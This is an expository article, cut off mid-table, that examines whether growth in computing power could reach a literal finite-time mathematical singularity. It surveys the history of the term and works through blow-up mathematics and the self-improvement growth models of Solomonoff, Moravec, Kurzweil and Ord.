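# Can growth in computing power reach a mathematical singularity in a finite universe?

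## What is meant by a singularity in computing power

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which machines improve so quickly that nobody can forecast what follows. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a usable value, often because some quantity in it grows to infinity. Most writers on the subject use the word as a metaphor for very fast change. Taken literally, a singularity would mean that some measure of technology passes every finite level before a definite date, which is a much stronger claim. Computing power is a good quantity for testing that claim because people can measure it and physicists have worked out limits on how much a given amount of matter and energy could supply.

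### What computing power measures

Computing power is the number of elementary operations that a machine does per second. The machine may be a single chip or all the computers on Earth together. An elementary operation is a small fixed step, such as switching one bit (a 0 or 1) or adding two numbers. Counting a different step changes the figure by a roughly constant factor, so the choice cannot make a finite quantity infinite.

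People often confuse three other quantities with computing power. The first is total computation, the number of operations added up over time. A calculator running forever at a constant speed would eventually exceed any finite total, so an unlimited total does not require a singularity.

Memory is the number of bits a machine can hold at once. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on memory, which Anders Sandberg cites in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Under this limit, one kilogram of matter within a radius of one metre can store at most roughly 10^43 bits. The limit alone does not determine how many times a second the machine could rewrite those bits.

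The last of the three is efficiency, which people measure in operations per dollar or per joule. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did much to popularise the singularity, works mainly with the dollar version. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that speed per unit cost is the best measure of progress because it reflects every kind of cleverness in computer design, not just smaller transistors. That is a fair reason for tracking it. But in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he calls the same quantity the "power" of computation. This is misleading, because a slow computer given away for free would have infinite operations per dollar without being any faster.

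Computing power is efficiency multiplied by spending. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's forecast this way. He expected a thousand dollars to buy about 10^17 operations per second in the early 2030s, and he estimated that the world spent over 10^11 dollars a year on computation when he wrote. Even at that earlier level of spending, the world would then buy about 10^25 operations per second each year, which is very large but finite.

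### Infinity in a formula

One divided by a hundredth is a hundred, and one divided by a millionth is a million. As the divisor shrinks toward zero, the result grows past every finite number, and at zero it is undefined. Mathematicians say that the function 1/x has a singularity at zero. A quantity has a finite-time singularity, also called a divergence or blow-up, if it passes every finite level before some definite date. The philosopher Toby Ord uses essentially this definition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of how AI systems might speed up their own development.

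Computing power reaches a singularity if it grows past every finite level before some fixed date. Growth without limit is not enough, because a computer that gained a million operations per second every year would eventually pass any given level, but there is no date by which it would have passed them all. A singularity does occur if the computer's speed doubles after one year, again after another six months, and again after another three, with each wait half as long as the one before. These infinitely many waits add up to two years, so the computer exceeds any given speed before the two years are over, and the rule assigns no speed at the two-year mark itself.

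Physicists generally take infinities like this as a sign that the model has stopped applying. The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, gives the example of an early model of the atom in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Calculation showed that such electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second. Since the model treated both as points, the distance between them would shrink to zero and the attraction would become infinite. Atoms don't collapse this way, and over the next few decades physicists replaced the model with quantum theory, which doesn't predict the collapse.

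Hut's other example is the black hole. General relativity, the best available theory of gravity, predicts a point of infinite density at its centre. Physicists still speak of "the singularity", but Hut explains that the word is their shorthand for an unknown core that they expect a better theory to describe without infinities.

The planetary model was wrong about every ordinary atom at every moment. General relativity works well outside black holes, which astronomers have confirmed exist, and breaks down only deep inside them. So if a model reaches infinity, including a model of computing power, we can infer that it fails somewhere before that point, but not how far before.

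Ord reads models of runaway growth the same way, and is not sure that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. A curve that goes to infinity might still match real growth closely through many powers of ten before the two diverge. Sandberg similarly criticizes people who assume that a "singularity" must involve a mathematical one and dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. Hut comes close to doing this when he calls talk of a technological singularity a glaring misunderstanding. His main evidence is that trends such as Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, cannot continue beyond their range of validity. He is right, but this is true of any trend, including a slow one, and it doesn't establish how high the trend goes first.

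### The word in futurism

The earliest well-known use of the term comes from a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam (1958) recalled it in one sentence of *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his late friend. He wrote that humanity appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not continue in its familiar form.

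It is hard to tell whether either man meant a literal infinity. The sentence names no quantity that might become infinite, and it refers only to an appearance. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function swings so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to any value, rather than climbing steadily to infinity. A page later, Ulam remarks that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is already known, and singularities obstruct it. Ulam may not have meant to connect the two remarks, but if they are connected, they suggest a place where extrapolation fails more than a quantity that becomes infinite. The blog essay *singularity as phase transition* (2011) instead reads the first remark as a cryptic call to explore a mathematical singularity,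 which seems a lot to infer from one remembered conversation.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. His argument does not involve an infinity, but it does not rule one out, because it sets neither a rate of improvement nor an upper limit. If each improvement were half the size of the previous one, the machines could keep improving forever while approaching a finite level of intelligence.

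Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the word and the mechanism together. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he dates his first printed use of the idea to an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Vinge (1993) stated it more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He quoted both Ulam and Good, and observed that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind. Vinge considered the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

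Vinge called the event "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This is close to the physicists' reading, except that he was describing an event in the world, not a defect in an equation. He expected progress on ever shorter time scales and wrote of an "exponential runaway", but he did not claim that anything would become infinite. In a later interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he instead justified the name by saying that the world after the singularity is unknowable to people who live before it.

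In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He writes that growth would look vertical to an unenhanced human, but that mathematically the rates "will still be finite". He had said the same in 2001. The book's appendix does contain equations with a mathematical singularity, though he doubts that they describe the real world.

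Kevin Kelly objected, in The Technium, that an exponential curve seems about to shoot up to infinity "just about now" whenever one looks at it. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, never infinity. Density is finite at the event horizon, but an observer outside cannot see past it because no signal from behind it gets out. He also agreed with Kelly that the singularity is not a discrete event. His date of 2045 marks the year in which he expected people to have enough computation to transform society, and none of his curves goes to infinity then.

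Sandberg's survey lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. The main groups are accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The ninth meaning is "infinite progress" in a finite time, which he says few people, if any, find plausible. He names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted an infinite store of information at the end of a collapsing universe. Some scientists would prefer not to use the word in futurism at all. The forecaster Theodore Modis recalls that the scientists at the BBC programme *Horizon* reserved "singularity" for mathematical functions and phenomena such as the big bang.

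### Felten's argument

In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten argues against a literal singularity. He treats the singularity as a claim about the growth rate of machine intelligence, and begins with exponential growth, in which a quantity increases in proportion to its present size and so has a constant doubling time. A bank balance that earns 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23. Felten states Moore's law as a doubling of the speed and capacity of computers every 18 months, or growth of about 60% a year. Over fifty years this comes to 33 doublings, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase. The rate is remarkable, but this is still ordinary exponential growth, and Felten sees no reason to expect strange behaviour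 from it.

A literal singularity would require machine intelligence to grow faster than any exponential, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking and finally reaches zero. Felten adds that super-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential, is not sufficient, because the ordinary kind never reaches infinity in a finite time. He knows of no theoretical reason to expect the kind that does, and he says that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows super-exponentially.

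The mathematics is right, but in the comments Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected to the last claim. He pointed out that the world's population once grew by 0.001% a year, later by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Economic output also grew faster over the long run, although its growth has been roughly exponential since 1950. The idea has some support in theory too, since the economist Michael Kremer published a model of population and technology in 1993 that has a finite-time singularity. Christiano expects growth to slow before it reaches any fundamental limit, so he was not defending a literal infinity. He asks whether growth could first reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would be content to call a singularity. He and Felten largely agree about infinity, but they may disagree widely about how fast growth could become before it stops.

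Felten's argument has a further gap, which much of the literature shares. His figures are for computers, but the claim he tests is about intelligence. Whether computing power becomes infinite has a fixed answer, because it can be measured in operations per second. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the answer depends on how it is measured. For example, if a program's score on some test climbs to 100% on a certain date, its ratio of right answers to wrong ones goes to infinity on that date, even though the percentage stops at 100.

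### Three questions in one

Whether computing power can have a singularity involves three questions, each needing a different kind of evidence. One is whether exponential growth, the kind that Moore's law describes, diverges. This question is purely mathematical, so facts about chips or galaxies don't affect the answer.

Whether any realistic growth in computing power would diverge is a separate question. The obvious candidate is a feedback loop in which computers help to design faster computers. Whether that loop diverges depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next and how long each round takes, both of which must be measured or estimated.

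The remaining question is whether physical bounds rule out divergence regardless of how the growth comes about. A physical bound is a limit that the laws of nature set on the speed, memory, energy use or total amount of computation. These quantities should be treated separately because a limit on the bits in a box does not by itself limit operations per second, and neither limits the number of boxes.

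Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. A feedback loop could diverge in a mathematical model while a physical bound stopped the real machines. The model might then describe most of the growth correctly but fail near the end. A bound many powers of ten above today's computers could exclude infinity and still leave room for an enormous rise in computing power.

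## Which kinds of growth reach infinity in a finite time

Whether a quantity reaches infinity in a finite time depends on how its speed of growth changes as it gets bigger. Let A be computing power and t be time, so the derivative dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising. A growth law is an equation that gives dA/dt for each value of A. Computing power might follow such a law because computers help people design faster computers, but the mathematics is the same whatever the reason.

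### Exponential growth

As a growth law, exponential growth is

dA/dt = kA

Here k is the growth rate, which is 0.1 for growth of 10% a year. Dividing both sides by A and adding up the changes from the start gives log(A/A₀) = kt, where A₀ is the starting value and log is the natural logarithm. It follows that

A = A₀e^(kt)

where e is about 2.718. This formula gives a finite number for every date, and a larger k does not change that. If a computer's speed doubled every second for a year, it would rise by a factor with about 9.5 million digits, which is still finite. A varying growth rate makes no difference either, as long as it stays below some fixed ceiling. Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove this as part of a more general theorem.

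We can also see this from the doubling time, which is constant at log 2 divided by k. Passing every finite level takes infinitely many doublings, and since each doubling takes the same amount of time, the total time is infinite.

Nothing in this calculation assumes a shortage of energy, materials or money. Exponential growth therefore has no singularity even with unlimited resources.

### Powers above one

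Economists often allow for faster or slower growth by raising A to a power r:

dA/dt = kA^r

When r is 1, growth is exponential again. When r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles its speed of growth, so A grows more slowly than an exponential. For example, A grows in a straight line when r = 0, and eventually grows as the square of time when r = ½. A never reaches infinity in a finite time if r is 1 or less.

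When r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles its speed of growth. Dividing both sides by A^r and adding up the changes now gives

(1/A₀^(r−1) − 1/A^(r−1)) / (r − 1) = kt

As A grows, the term 1/A^(r−1) shrinks towards zero, so the left side stays below a fixed number however large A becomes. The right side keeps rising with time. The two sides can only remain equal until the date

T = 1 / ((r − 1)kA₀^(r−1))

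and A passes every finite level before then. Solving for A shows that it varies as one over a power of the time left, T − t, which is hyperbolic growth. Polyanin and Shingareva (2017), in *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations*, give the same solution and note that it does not exist at T or afterwards.

The result again follows from the doubling time, which shrinks by a factor of 2^(r−1) with each doubling of A. With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, like the halving waits described earlier.

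### A worked example

Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year. One follows the exponential law and equals e^(0.1t) after t years. The other follows the law with r = 2 and equals 10/(10 − t).

| Time | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.105 | 1.111 |
| 5 years | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 years | 2.12 | 4 |
| 8.75 years | 2.40 | 8 |
| 9.9 years | 2.69 | 100 |
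| About 5 minutes before year 10 | 2.72 | 1,000,000 |

After a year the curves differ by about half a percent. The hyperbola then doubles at shorter and shorter intervals. It reaches only 10 by year nine, but it reaches a billion about a third of a second before year ten, and at year ten it has no value. The exponential is at 2.7 in year ten and takes 138 years to reach a million.

The time growth takes to reach infinity depends strongly on r. If growth starts at 10% a year, that time is 10/(r − 1) years, which is 5 years for r = 3, 100 years for r = 1.1 and 10,000 years for r = 1.001.

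A computer calculation of such a curve can easily miss the infinity. A spreadsheet that approximates the hyperbola by adding 0.1A² once a year gives about 6.1 at year ten, when the true value becomes infinite, and its numbers keep rising after that date. Polyanin and Shingareva describe similar failures in standard numerical methods that use fixed time steps. Some step over the date of infinity and soon afterwards produce a number too large for the machine, without showing the user what went wrong. Others give negative values before the date arrives. One of their remedies is to raise A by a fixed ratio at each step and calculate how long the step takes. These times add up to T.

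### The general test

The same idea works for growth laws that are not powers. Write the law as

dA/dt = f(A)

where f can be any continuous function that is positive at every level from A₀ upwards. When A is rising at speed f(A), it takes a time of dA/f(A) to climb by a small amount dA. Adding up these times over the whole climb from A₀ to infinity gives the blow-up integral:

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

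If the integral is finite, A passes every finite level before the date T. If it is infinite, A stays finite at every date, so there is no singularity. Mathematicians call this Osgood's test, and Ichida (2026) states it as a necessary and sufficient condition in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*. f must stay positive because A could otherwise stop growing at a level where f is zero.

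The test works even if we don't know the exact growth law. If A always grows at least as fast as some law with a finite integral, it reaches infinity no later than that law predicts. If it never grows faster than some law with an infinite integral, it can't reach infinity in a finite time.

The results for six laws are below, with k set to 1. In the logarithmic cases, A must start above 1 so that log A is positive.

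| dA/dt | Time to infinity | Shape of the growth | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | infinite | e^t | No |
| A log A | infinite | e^(e^t) | No |
| A(log A)² | 1/log A₀ | e^(1/(T − t)) | Yes |
| A^1.001 | 1000/A₀^0.001 | 1/(T − t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | 1/A₀ | 1/(T − t) | Yes |
| e^A | e^(−A₀) | −log(T − t) | Yes |

The law A log A is the most instructive because it produces super-exponential growth without a singularity. Its blow-up integral involves log(log A), which grows without limit, but so slowly that it is only about 5.4 when A is 10^100. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t. This growth is called double exponential because the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. The number of digits in A therefore doubles at regular intervals, from 10 to 20 to 40 and so on, but it is finite at every date, so A is too.

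Squaring the logarithm is enough to produce a singularity. Under A log A, the proportional growth rate is log A, which rises by the same amount each time A doubles, so the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. Their sum slowly passes every finite number, so A never reaches infinity in a finite time. Under A(log A)², the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and their sum never exceeds about 1.64.

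Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the growth law A log A is one of an infinite family. Multiplying it by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, multiplying that by log(log(log A)) gives a quadruple exponential, and none of these has a singularity. But raising the last factor in any of them to a power even slightly above one produces a singularity. There is therefore little room between exponential and singular growth, at least for laws of this kind. Ord thinks a real process could still fall in that range, for example if the number of AI researchers grew at a rate proportional to that number times its logarithm. He notes that Kurzweil preferred A log A to A raised to a power above one because it avoids the infinity.

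### How different two singularities can look

Growth laws that lead to infinity in a finite time can produce very different curves. Suppose three quantities grow at the rates A(log A)², A² and e^A, where A is the quantity's current value, and their starting values are chosen so that all three reach infinity at t = 1. Their formulas are then e^(1/(1 − t)), 1/(1 − t) and −log(1 − t). At t = 0.99, their values are about 10^43, 100 and 4.6.

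If the curve for e^A takes a year to climb from zero to infinity, it has reached only about 17 with one second left. Someone watching it would see nothing remarkable until the last moment, even though e^A grows faster than any power of A. The curve for A^1.001, by contrast, looks almost exactly like an exponential for thousands of years and reaches enormous values long before it becomes infinite.

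In the three-way comparison, the hyperbola is the logarithm of the largest curve, and the smallest curve is the logarithm of the hyperbola. A number's logarithm grows without limit whenever the number does, so switching to a logarithmic scale cannot remove a singularity or change its date. Ord makes this point about measures of AI capability, and it also applies to computing power measured in operations per second.

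### What a shrinking doubling time shows

As Felten said, a singularity requires the doubling time to fall to zero, but that condition is not sufficient. If a quantity A grows at a rate of A log A, its doubling time falls toward zero, yet A never reaches infinity in a finite time.

Ord gives another example that looks more like real data. Suppose that some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is easy to mistake for a hyperbola early on. After five years it would have risen by a factor of about 10^78 but would still be finite. In the general test, this curve corresponds to A multiplied by the square root of log A, which grows even more slowly than A log A.

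A falling doubling time may also level off at some positive value. Growth would then become an ordinary exponential, though faster than the original one. Growth reaches a singularity only if the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, and a few falling values are not enough to show that.

### Growth that also depends on the date

The test so far assumes that the speed of growth depends on A alone. In practice it may also depend on things that change for other reasons, such as investment or the number of engineers. We can represent them by a factor a(t) that multiplies the original law:

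dA/dt = a(t)f(A)

*A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010) extends the test to this case. When the factor a(t) is positive, A reaches infinity in a finite time only if the integral of a(t) over all future time exceeds the blow-up integral of f. A law that has a singularity under constant conditions can therefore have none if outside support fades too soon.

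An example from Polyanin and Shingareva shows that a small change in one parameter can decide whether growth reaches infinity. Let A start at 1 and grow at the rate (b − t)A². The outside factor, (b − t), starts at b, falls steadily to zero at time b and is negative afterwards. Its total up to time b is b²/2. The blow-up integral for A² is 1, so A reaches infinity only if b is at least the square root of 2, about 1.414. With b = 1.38, A peaks at about 21 and then declines. With b about 3% higher, at 1.42, A reaches infinity at about t = 1.29.

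### A finite level with an infinite slope

A growth curve can also break down without A becoming infinite. Consider

A = 1 − √(1 − t)

which is one minus the square root of the time left before t = 1. It starts at 0, reaches 0.5 at t = 0.75 and 0.9 at t = 0.99, and never goes above 1. Its slope is 1 at t = 0.75, 5 at t = 0.99 and 50 at t = 0.9999, and it passes every finite value before t = 1. The formula has no real value after that.

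The curve obeys the law dA/dt = 1/(2(1 − A)), whose right side becomes infinite at A = 1. The general test does not cover this case because it assumes that f is finite at every level. Mathematicians call this kind of breakdown "quenching". Ichida lists it with blow-up among the well-known finite-time singularities of differential equations. Anbar Jafari and colleagues include it in their definition of an AI singularity as a "gradient singularity".

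Even if the laws of physics prevented computing power from ever exceeding 1 in some unit, the speed at which people added it could still go to infinity, as it does in the curve above, which never exceeds 1. Ruling this out requires a separate limit on how quickly computing power can change.

Limiting one quantity may also fail to limit another. In one of Ichida's examples, a quantity u grows at a rate of 1/(1 − v), where v is a total of u's past values, with older values given less weight. The equations only make sense while v is below 1, but u goes to infinity as v approaches 1.

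Whether an infinite slope counts as a singularity in computing power is partly a matter of definition. Under the definition given earlier, the square-root curve has no singularity, although its rate of increase does. That definition seems better here because an infinite slope can be ordinary. For example, a model in which a data centre switches on instantaneously has an infinite slope at that moment, and nobody would call the event a singularity. But an argument that physics forbids every kind of singularity would also have to address infinite slopes.

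### Why measurements cannot settle the question

The blow-up integral runs to infinity, but any record of real growth covers only a finite range of A. Growth through that range took a finite time, so whether A reaches infinity in a finite time depends on how it grows beyond that range. Two laws could agree up to the level of the fastest computer ever built and then differ, with one continuing as A² and the other switching to proportional growth. Only the first would have a singularity.

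Anbar Jafari and colleagues are more hopeful about measurement. They propose plotting the logarithm of dA/dt against the logarithm of A and estimating the slope, which equals r for a power law. In their view, a slope that stays above one while resources are not a constraint is evidence of runaway growth, and companies could run the test on data they already collect. Their theorem, however, requires the slope to exceed one by some fixed margin at every level of A above a certain point, which no finite set of data can show.

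A slope above one produces a singularity only if it exceeds one by enough. For A log A, the slope is 1 + 1/log A, which is above one at every level, but there is no singularity. For A(log A)², there is a singularity. When A is 10^20, the two slopes are about 1.022 and 1.043. An estimate with an error of a few percent would be too imprecise to distinguish them, and even a perfect estimate at one level would not show how the slope changes at higher levels.

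Ord is more cautious. He would treat a slope above one as some evidence for an explosion and a slope below one as some evidence against it, but he doesn't think local measurements can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the law. He is right in both cases. A slope below one today, for example, does not prove that growth will stay slow, since f could rise more steeply at higher levels.

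Measuring A itself over time runs into the same difficulty. A curve with r = 1.001 reaches infinity in a finite time and an exponential does not, but if both start at 1 and grow at first by 10% a year, they differ by about 0.05% after ten years. They stay within a factor of two of each other for more than 360 years, while both rise by roughly sixteen powers of ten.

A distant ceiling is just as hard to detect from the evidence. Suppose A appears to grow at the hyperbolic rate 0.1A², but its true rate is 0.1A²(1 − A/10^30). When A is a million, the extra factor changes the rate by one part in 10^24, which is far too little to detect. Yet the true curve never passes 10^30, even though the hyperbola reaches infinity at year ten.

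## Models in which faster computers speed up their own improvement

Moore's law describes chips designed by human engineers. The engineers did not think any faster with each new generation of chips, so their steady work made computing speed, A, grow roughly exponentially, dA/dt = kA. If computers took over the design work, the pace of that work would rise in proportion to A. The growth equation would then gain a second factor of A and become dA/dt = kA², under which A reaches infinity in a finite time.

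Most models of runaway computing power start from this substitution. They differ in how much a faster computer speeds up research, which determines whether growth reaches a singularity.

### Researchers who speed up with their machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, described the idea in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems as good as human researchers then take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the same amount of work takes one year, then six months, then three. If this continued forever, all the doublings would take a total of four years. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter quotes this version and considers the argument behind it the most compelling one for a singularity.

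The four-year figure applies if the researchers' speed changes only at the end of each doubling. If their speed rose continuously, growth would follow dA/dt = kA² from the start, and A would reach infinity after about 2.9 years.

The argument goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, whose own model was slower and also took account of money. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that the cost of computing halves every four years as long as the community of computer scientists stays the same size. Let c be the size of that community, counting both humans and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If people spend money on AI at a rate R, then

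dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = kc

with k equal to log 2 divided by 4, or about 0.173. The first equation says that spending adds artificial researchers, and more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second says that a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate. Together they give

dc/dt = k(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term produces a singularity for any positive R. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that c would then reach infinity after 4.62 years, compared with 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 therefore delays the singularity by only about 17 years. Solving the equation exactly gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.

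Solomonoff took R = 0.1 as his main case. He guessed that in 1985 ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would have cost 100 billion dollars. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about 100 million by 2025, and spending ten million dollars a year from then on would lead to infinity around 2036. Solomonoff didn't believe this would happen. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high" and that such infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He did think it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

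In Solomonoff's equation, c takes nearly ten years to reach 10, and it reaches 100 only about six weeks before it becomes infinite. By then a dollar buys almost nine thousand times as much computing as at the start, and the cost is halving every two weeks. The forecast therefore needs the equations to hold until shortly before that point. Solomonoff recognized that the continued fall in cost was the critical assumption. He cited several upcoming technologies, but admitted that beyond those he had only faith based on past performance.

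### Subjective and outside time

In Yudkowsky's version, computers double in speed every two years by the researchers' clock, which is ordinary exponential growth. The singularity appears only on an outside observer's clock. After ten doublings, the researchers have lived through 20 years, and the observer has about a day and a half left of the original four years. After twenty doublings, the researchers have lived through 40 years, and the observer has two minutes left.

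Hutter concludes that an infinite subjective future would fit into a finite amount of outside time. He imagines a virtual society whose members and surroundings speed up together. They would notice the change only if they could observe the outside world, which would seem to slow down and eventually stop. He compares this to a black hole with the roles reversed. An astronaut who falls in reaches the centre in finite time by his own clock, while a distant observer waits forever to see him cross the event horizon.

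Computing power is measured in operations per outside second, so it would still have a singularity here, even though nobody inside would ever reach it. The model assumes that everything the work requires, including the factories, speeds up with the computers. Otherwise, two subjective years of work would not be enough for each doubling. Hutter accepts that physical machines would have to manufacture the new hardware. If some part of each round does not speed up, the time between doublings cannot keep halving. He expects the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, though he thinks computers could come close enough to one to transform the world.

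### Moravec's equations

The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce an infinity. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, began with two quantities, world knowledge W and computer speed V, and assumed that

V = e^W

The exponential reflects the way independent inventions multiply. An algorithm that needs half as many steps and a chip design that gets twice the computation from the same components together make a computer four times as useful. If a constant number of humans add to knowledge at a steady rate, W rises in a straight line and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the work, dW/dt = V and the speed follows dV/dt = V². If humans carry on while computers gradually overtake them, dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives

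dV/dt = V + V²

The first term dominates while V is small and the second once V is large, so growth shifts smoothly from exponential to hyperbolic. Computers contribute as much as humans when V = 1, and V becomes infinite exactly one doubling time of the human-driven trend later. The schedule below assumes that this doubling time is two years.

| Computers' contribution compared with humans' | Time left before infinity |
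|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3 years |
| 10% | 6.9 years |
| Equal | 2 years |
| 10 times | 3.3 months |
| 100 times | About 10 days |

Seven years before the end, the doubling time has fallen only from 24 months to about 22, a change that would be easy to miss in real data.

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Ihor Kendiukhov (2020) instead used an abrupt handover. AI grows exponentially until it equals its human engineer, then becomes the engineer and follows the squared law. He took 18 months as the doubling time and supposed that the best computers had a hundredth of the power of a brain. They would catch up in ten years and reach infinity 2.2 years later. An error of a factor of ten in the power of the brain would move the date by only five years. The singularity itself depends on the squared law, and Kendiukhov shows that a logarithmic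 dependence on the engineer's intelligence would remove it altogether. He regards an infinite level of AI as unreachable and uses it to model a sudden change of regime.

Moravec thought that V = e^W, in which computing power V grows exponentially with knowledge W, was "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and a larger stock of it takes more computation to search. He therefore tried weaker relationships between V and W. The model still produces a singularity if V is e raised to the square root of W, or even to its fourth root. If only the speed or only the number of computers is proportional to W, then V is proportional to W and knowledge grows exponentially, without a singularity. If both are proportional to W, total computing power grows as W² and there is a singularity again. With humans still contributing, knowledge in this last case follows the tangent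 function and reaches infinity at t = π/2.

In 1999 Moravec could not solve the cases between W and W², and guessed that growth there might be too fast to compute. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he found the dividing line described earlier, close to A log A, and admitted that he had been surprised to get a singularity from a power of just 2.

Moravec also expressed the threshold in terms of successive generations of machines, as Toby Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose each generation designs the next, and every design takes the same amount of work. The time each design takes is then inversely proportional to the speed of the machines doing it. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the total time grows without limit, but if it is n² times as fast, the total is finite. In the n² case, if the first design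 takes two years, infinitely many would take about 3.3 years. The dividing line is the product n log n log(log n) and so on, which speeds must outgrow by enough to make the total finite. Moore's law could therefore slow from exponential to quadratic progress per generation and still lead to a singularity in this model.

### The exchange with Kurzweil

Sandberg quotes Kurzweil's side of a 2003 discussion of these equations with Moravec and Vinge. Kurzweil saw no good theoretical reason for knowledge to grow at a rate equal to its size raised to a power above one, but he could justify a rate equal to its size times the logarithm of its size. His example was the Internet, which does not become twice as valuable to him when the number of users doubles. He supposed that its value to each user rises as the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value rises as n log n. That suggested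 the law dA/dt = kA log A for knowledge, A, which gives double-exponential growth.

His other reason, which Ord quotes, was that it is hard to see how "infinite information processing" could come from "a finite world".

The network argument is weak, because a network's value to its users is not the same as the rate at which it produces new knowledge. The argument that a finite world would stop hyperbolic growth is sound as far as it goes, but a finite world would stop the double exponential growth in Kurzweil's own law just as surely. A double exponential that starts near 3 passes 10^100 after only 5.4 units of time, where one unit is the time its logarithm takes to grow by a factor of e.

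In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil reached the double exponential another way. He let knowledge grow in proportion to computer speed multiplied by the resources spent on computing, and assumed that those resources grow exponentially for separate reasons. Sandberg questions this separation, because better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computers. He concludes that any such feedback would produce a singularity. That is slightly too strong, since resources that rose only as the logarithm of knowledge would again give A log A growth, which has no singularity. He would be right if resources rose as any positive power of knowledge, however small.

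### The version from growth economics

The models so far mostly ignore a familiar fact about research, which is that it gets harder. Economists have a standard way to include this. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a theory of growth with the equation

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. With λ = 0.8, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 1.74. The exponent β allows for ideas becoming harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by about 29%. A constant number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth in this model. Technology then grows as t^(1/β), or as the square of time when β is 0.5.

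AI changes this because it can supply the researchers. Ord sets out the step that recent papers take. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the computing power that runs it. The amount of AI labour is C multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same machines. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

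If C stays constant, this is the power law of the previous section with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular when λ > β, meaning the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r is 1.3. Raising β to 0.9 lowers r to 0.9, and A eventually grows as the tenth power of time. In the table below, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year.

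| Time | β = 0.5 (r = 1.3) | Exponential | β = 0.9 (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 2 | 2.0 |
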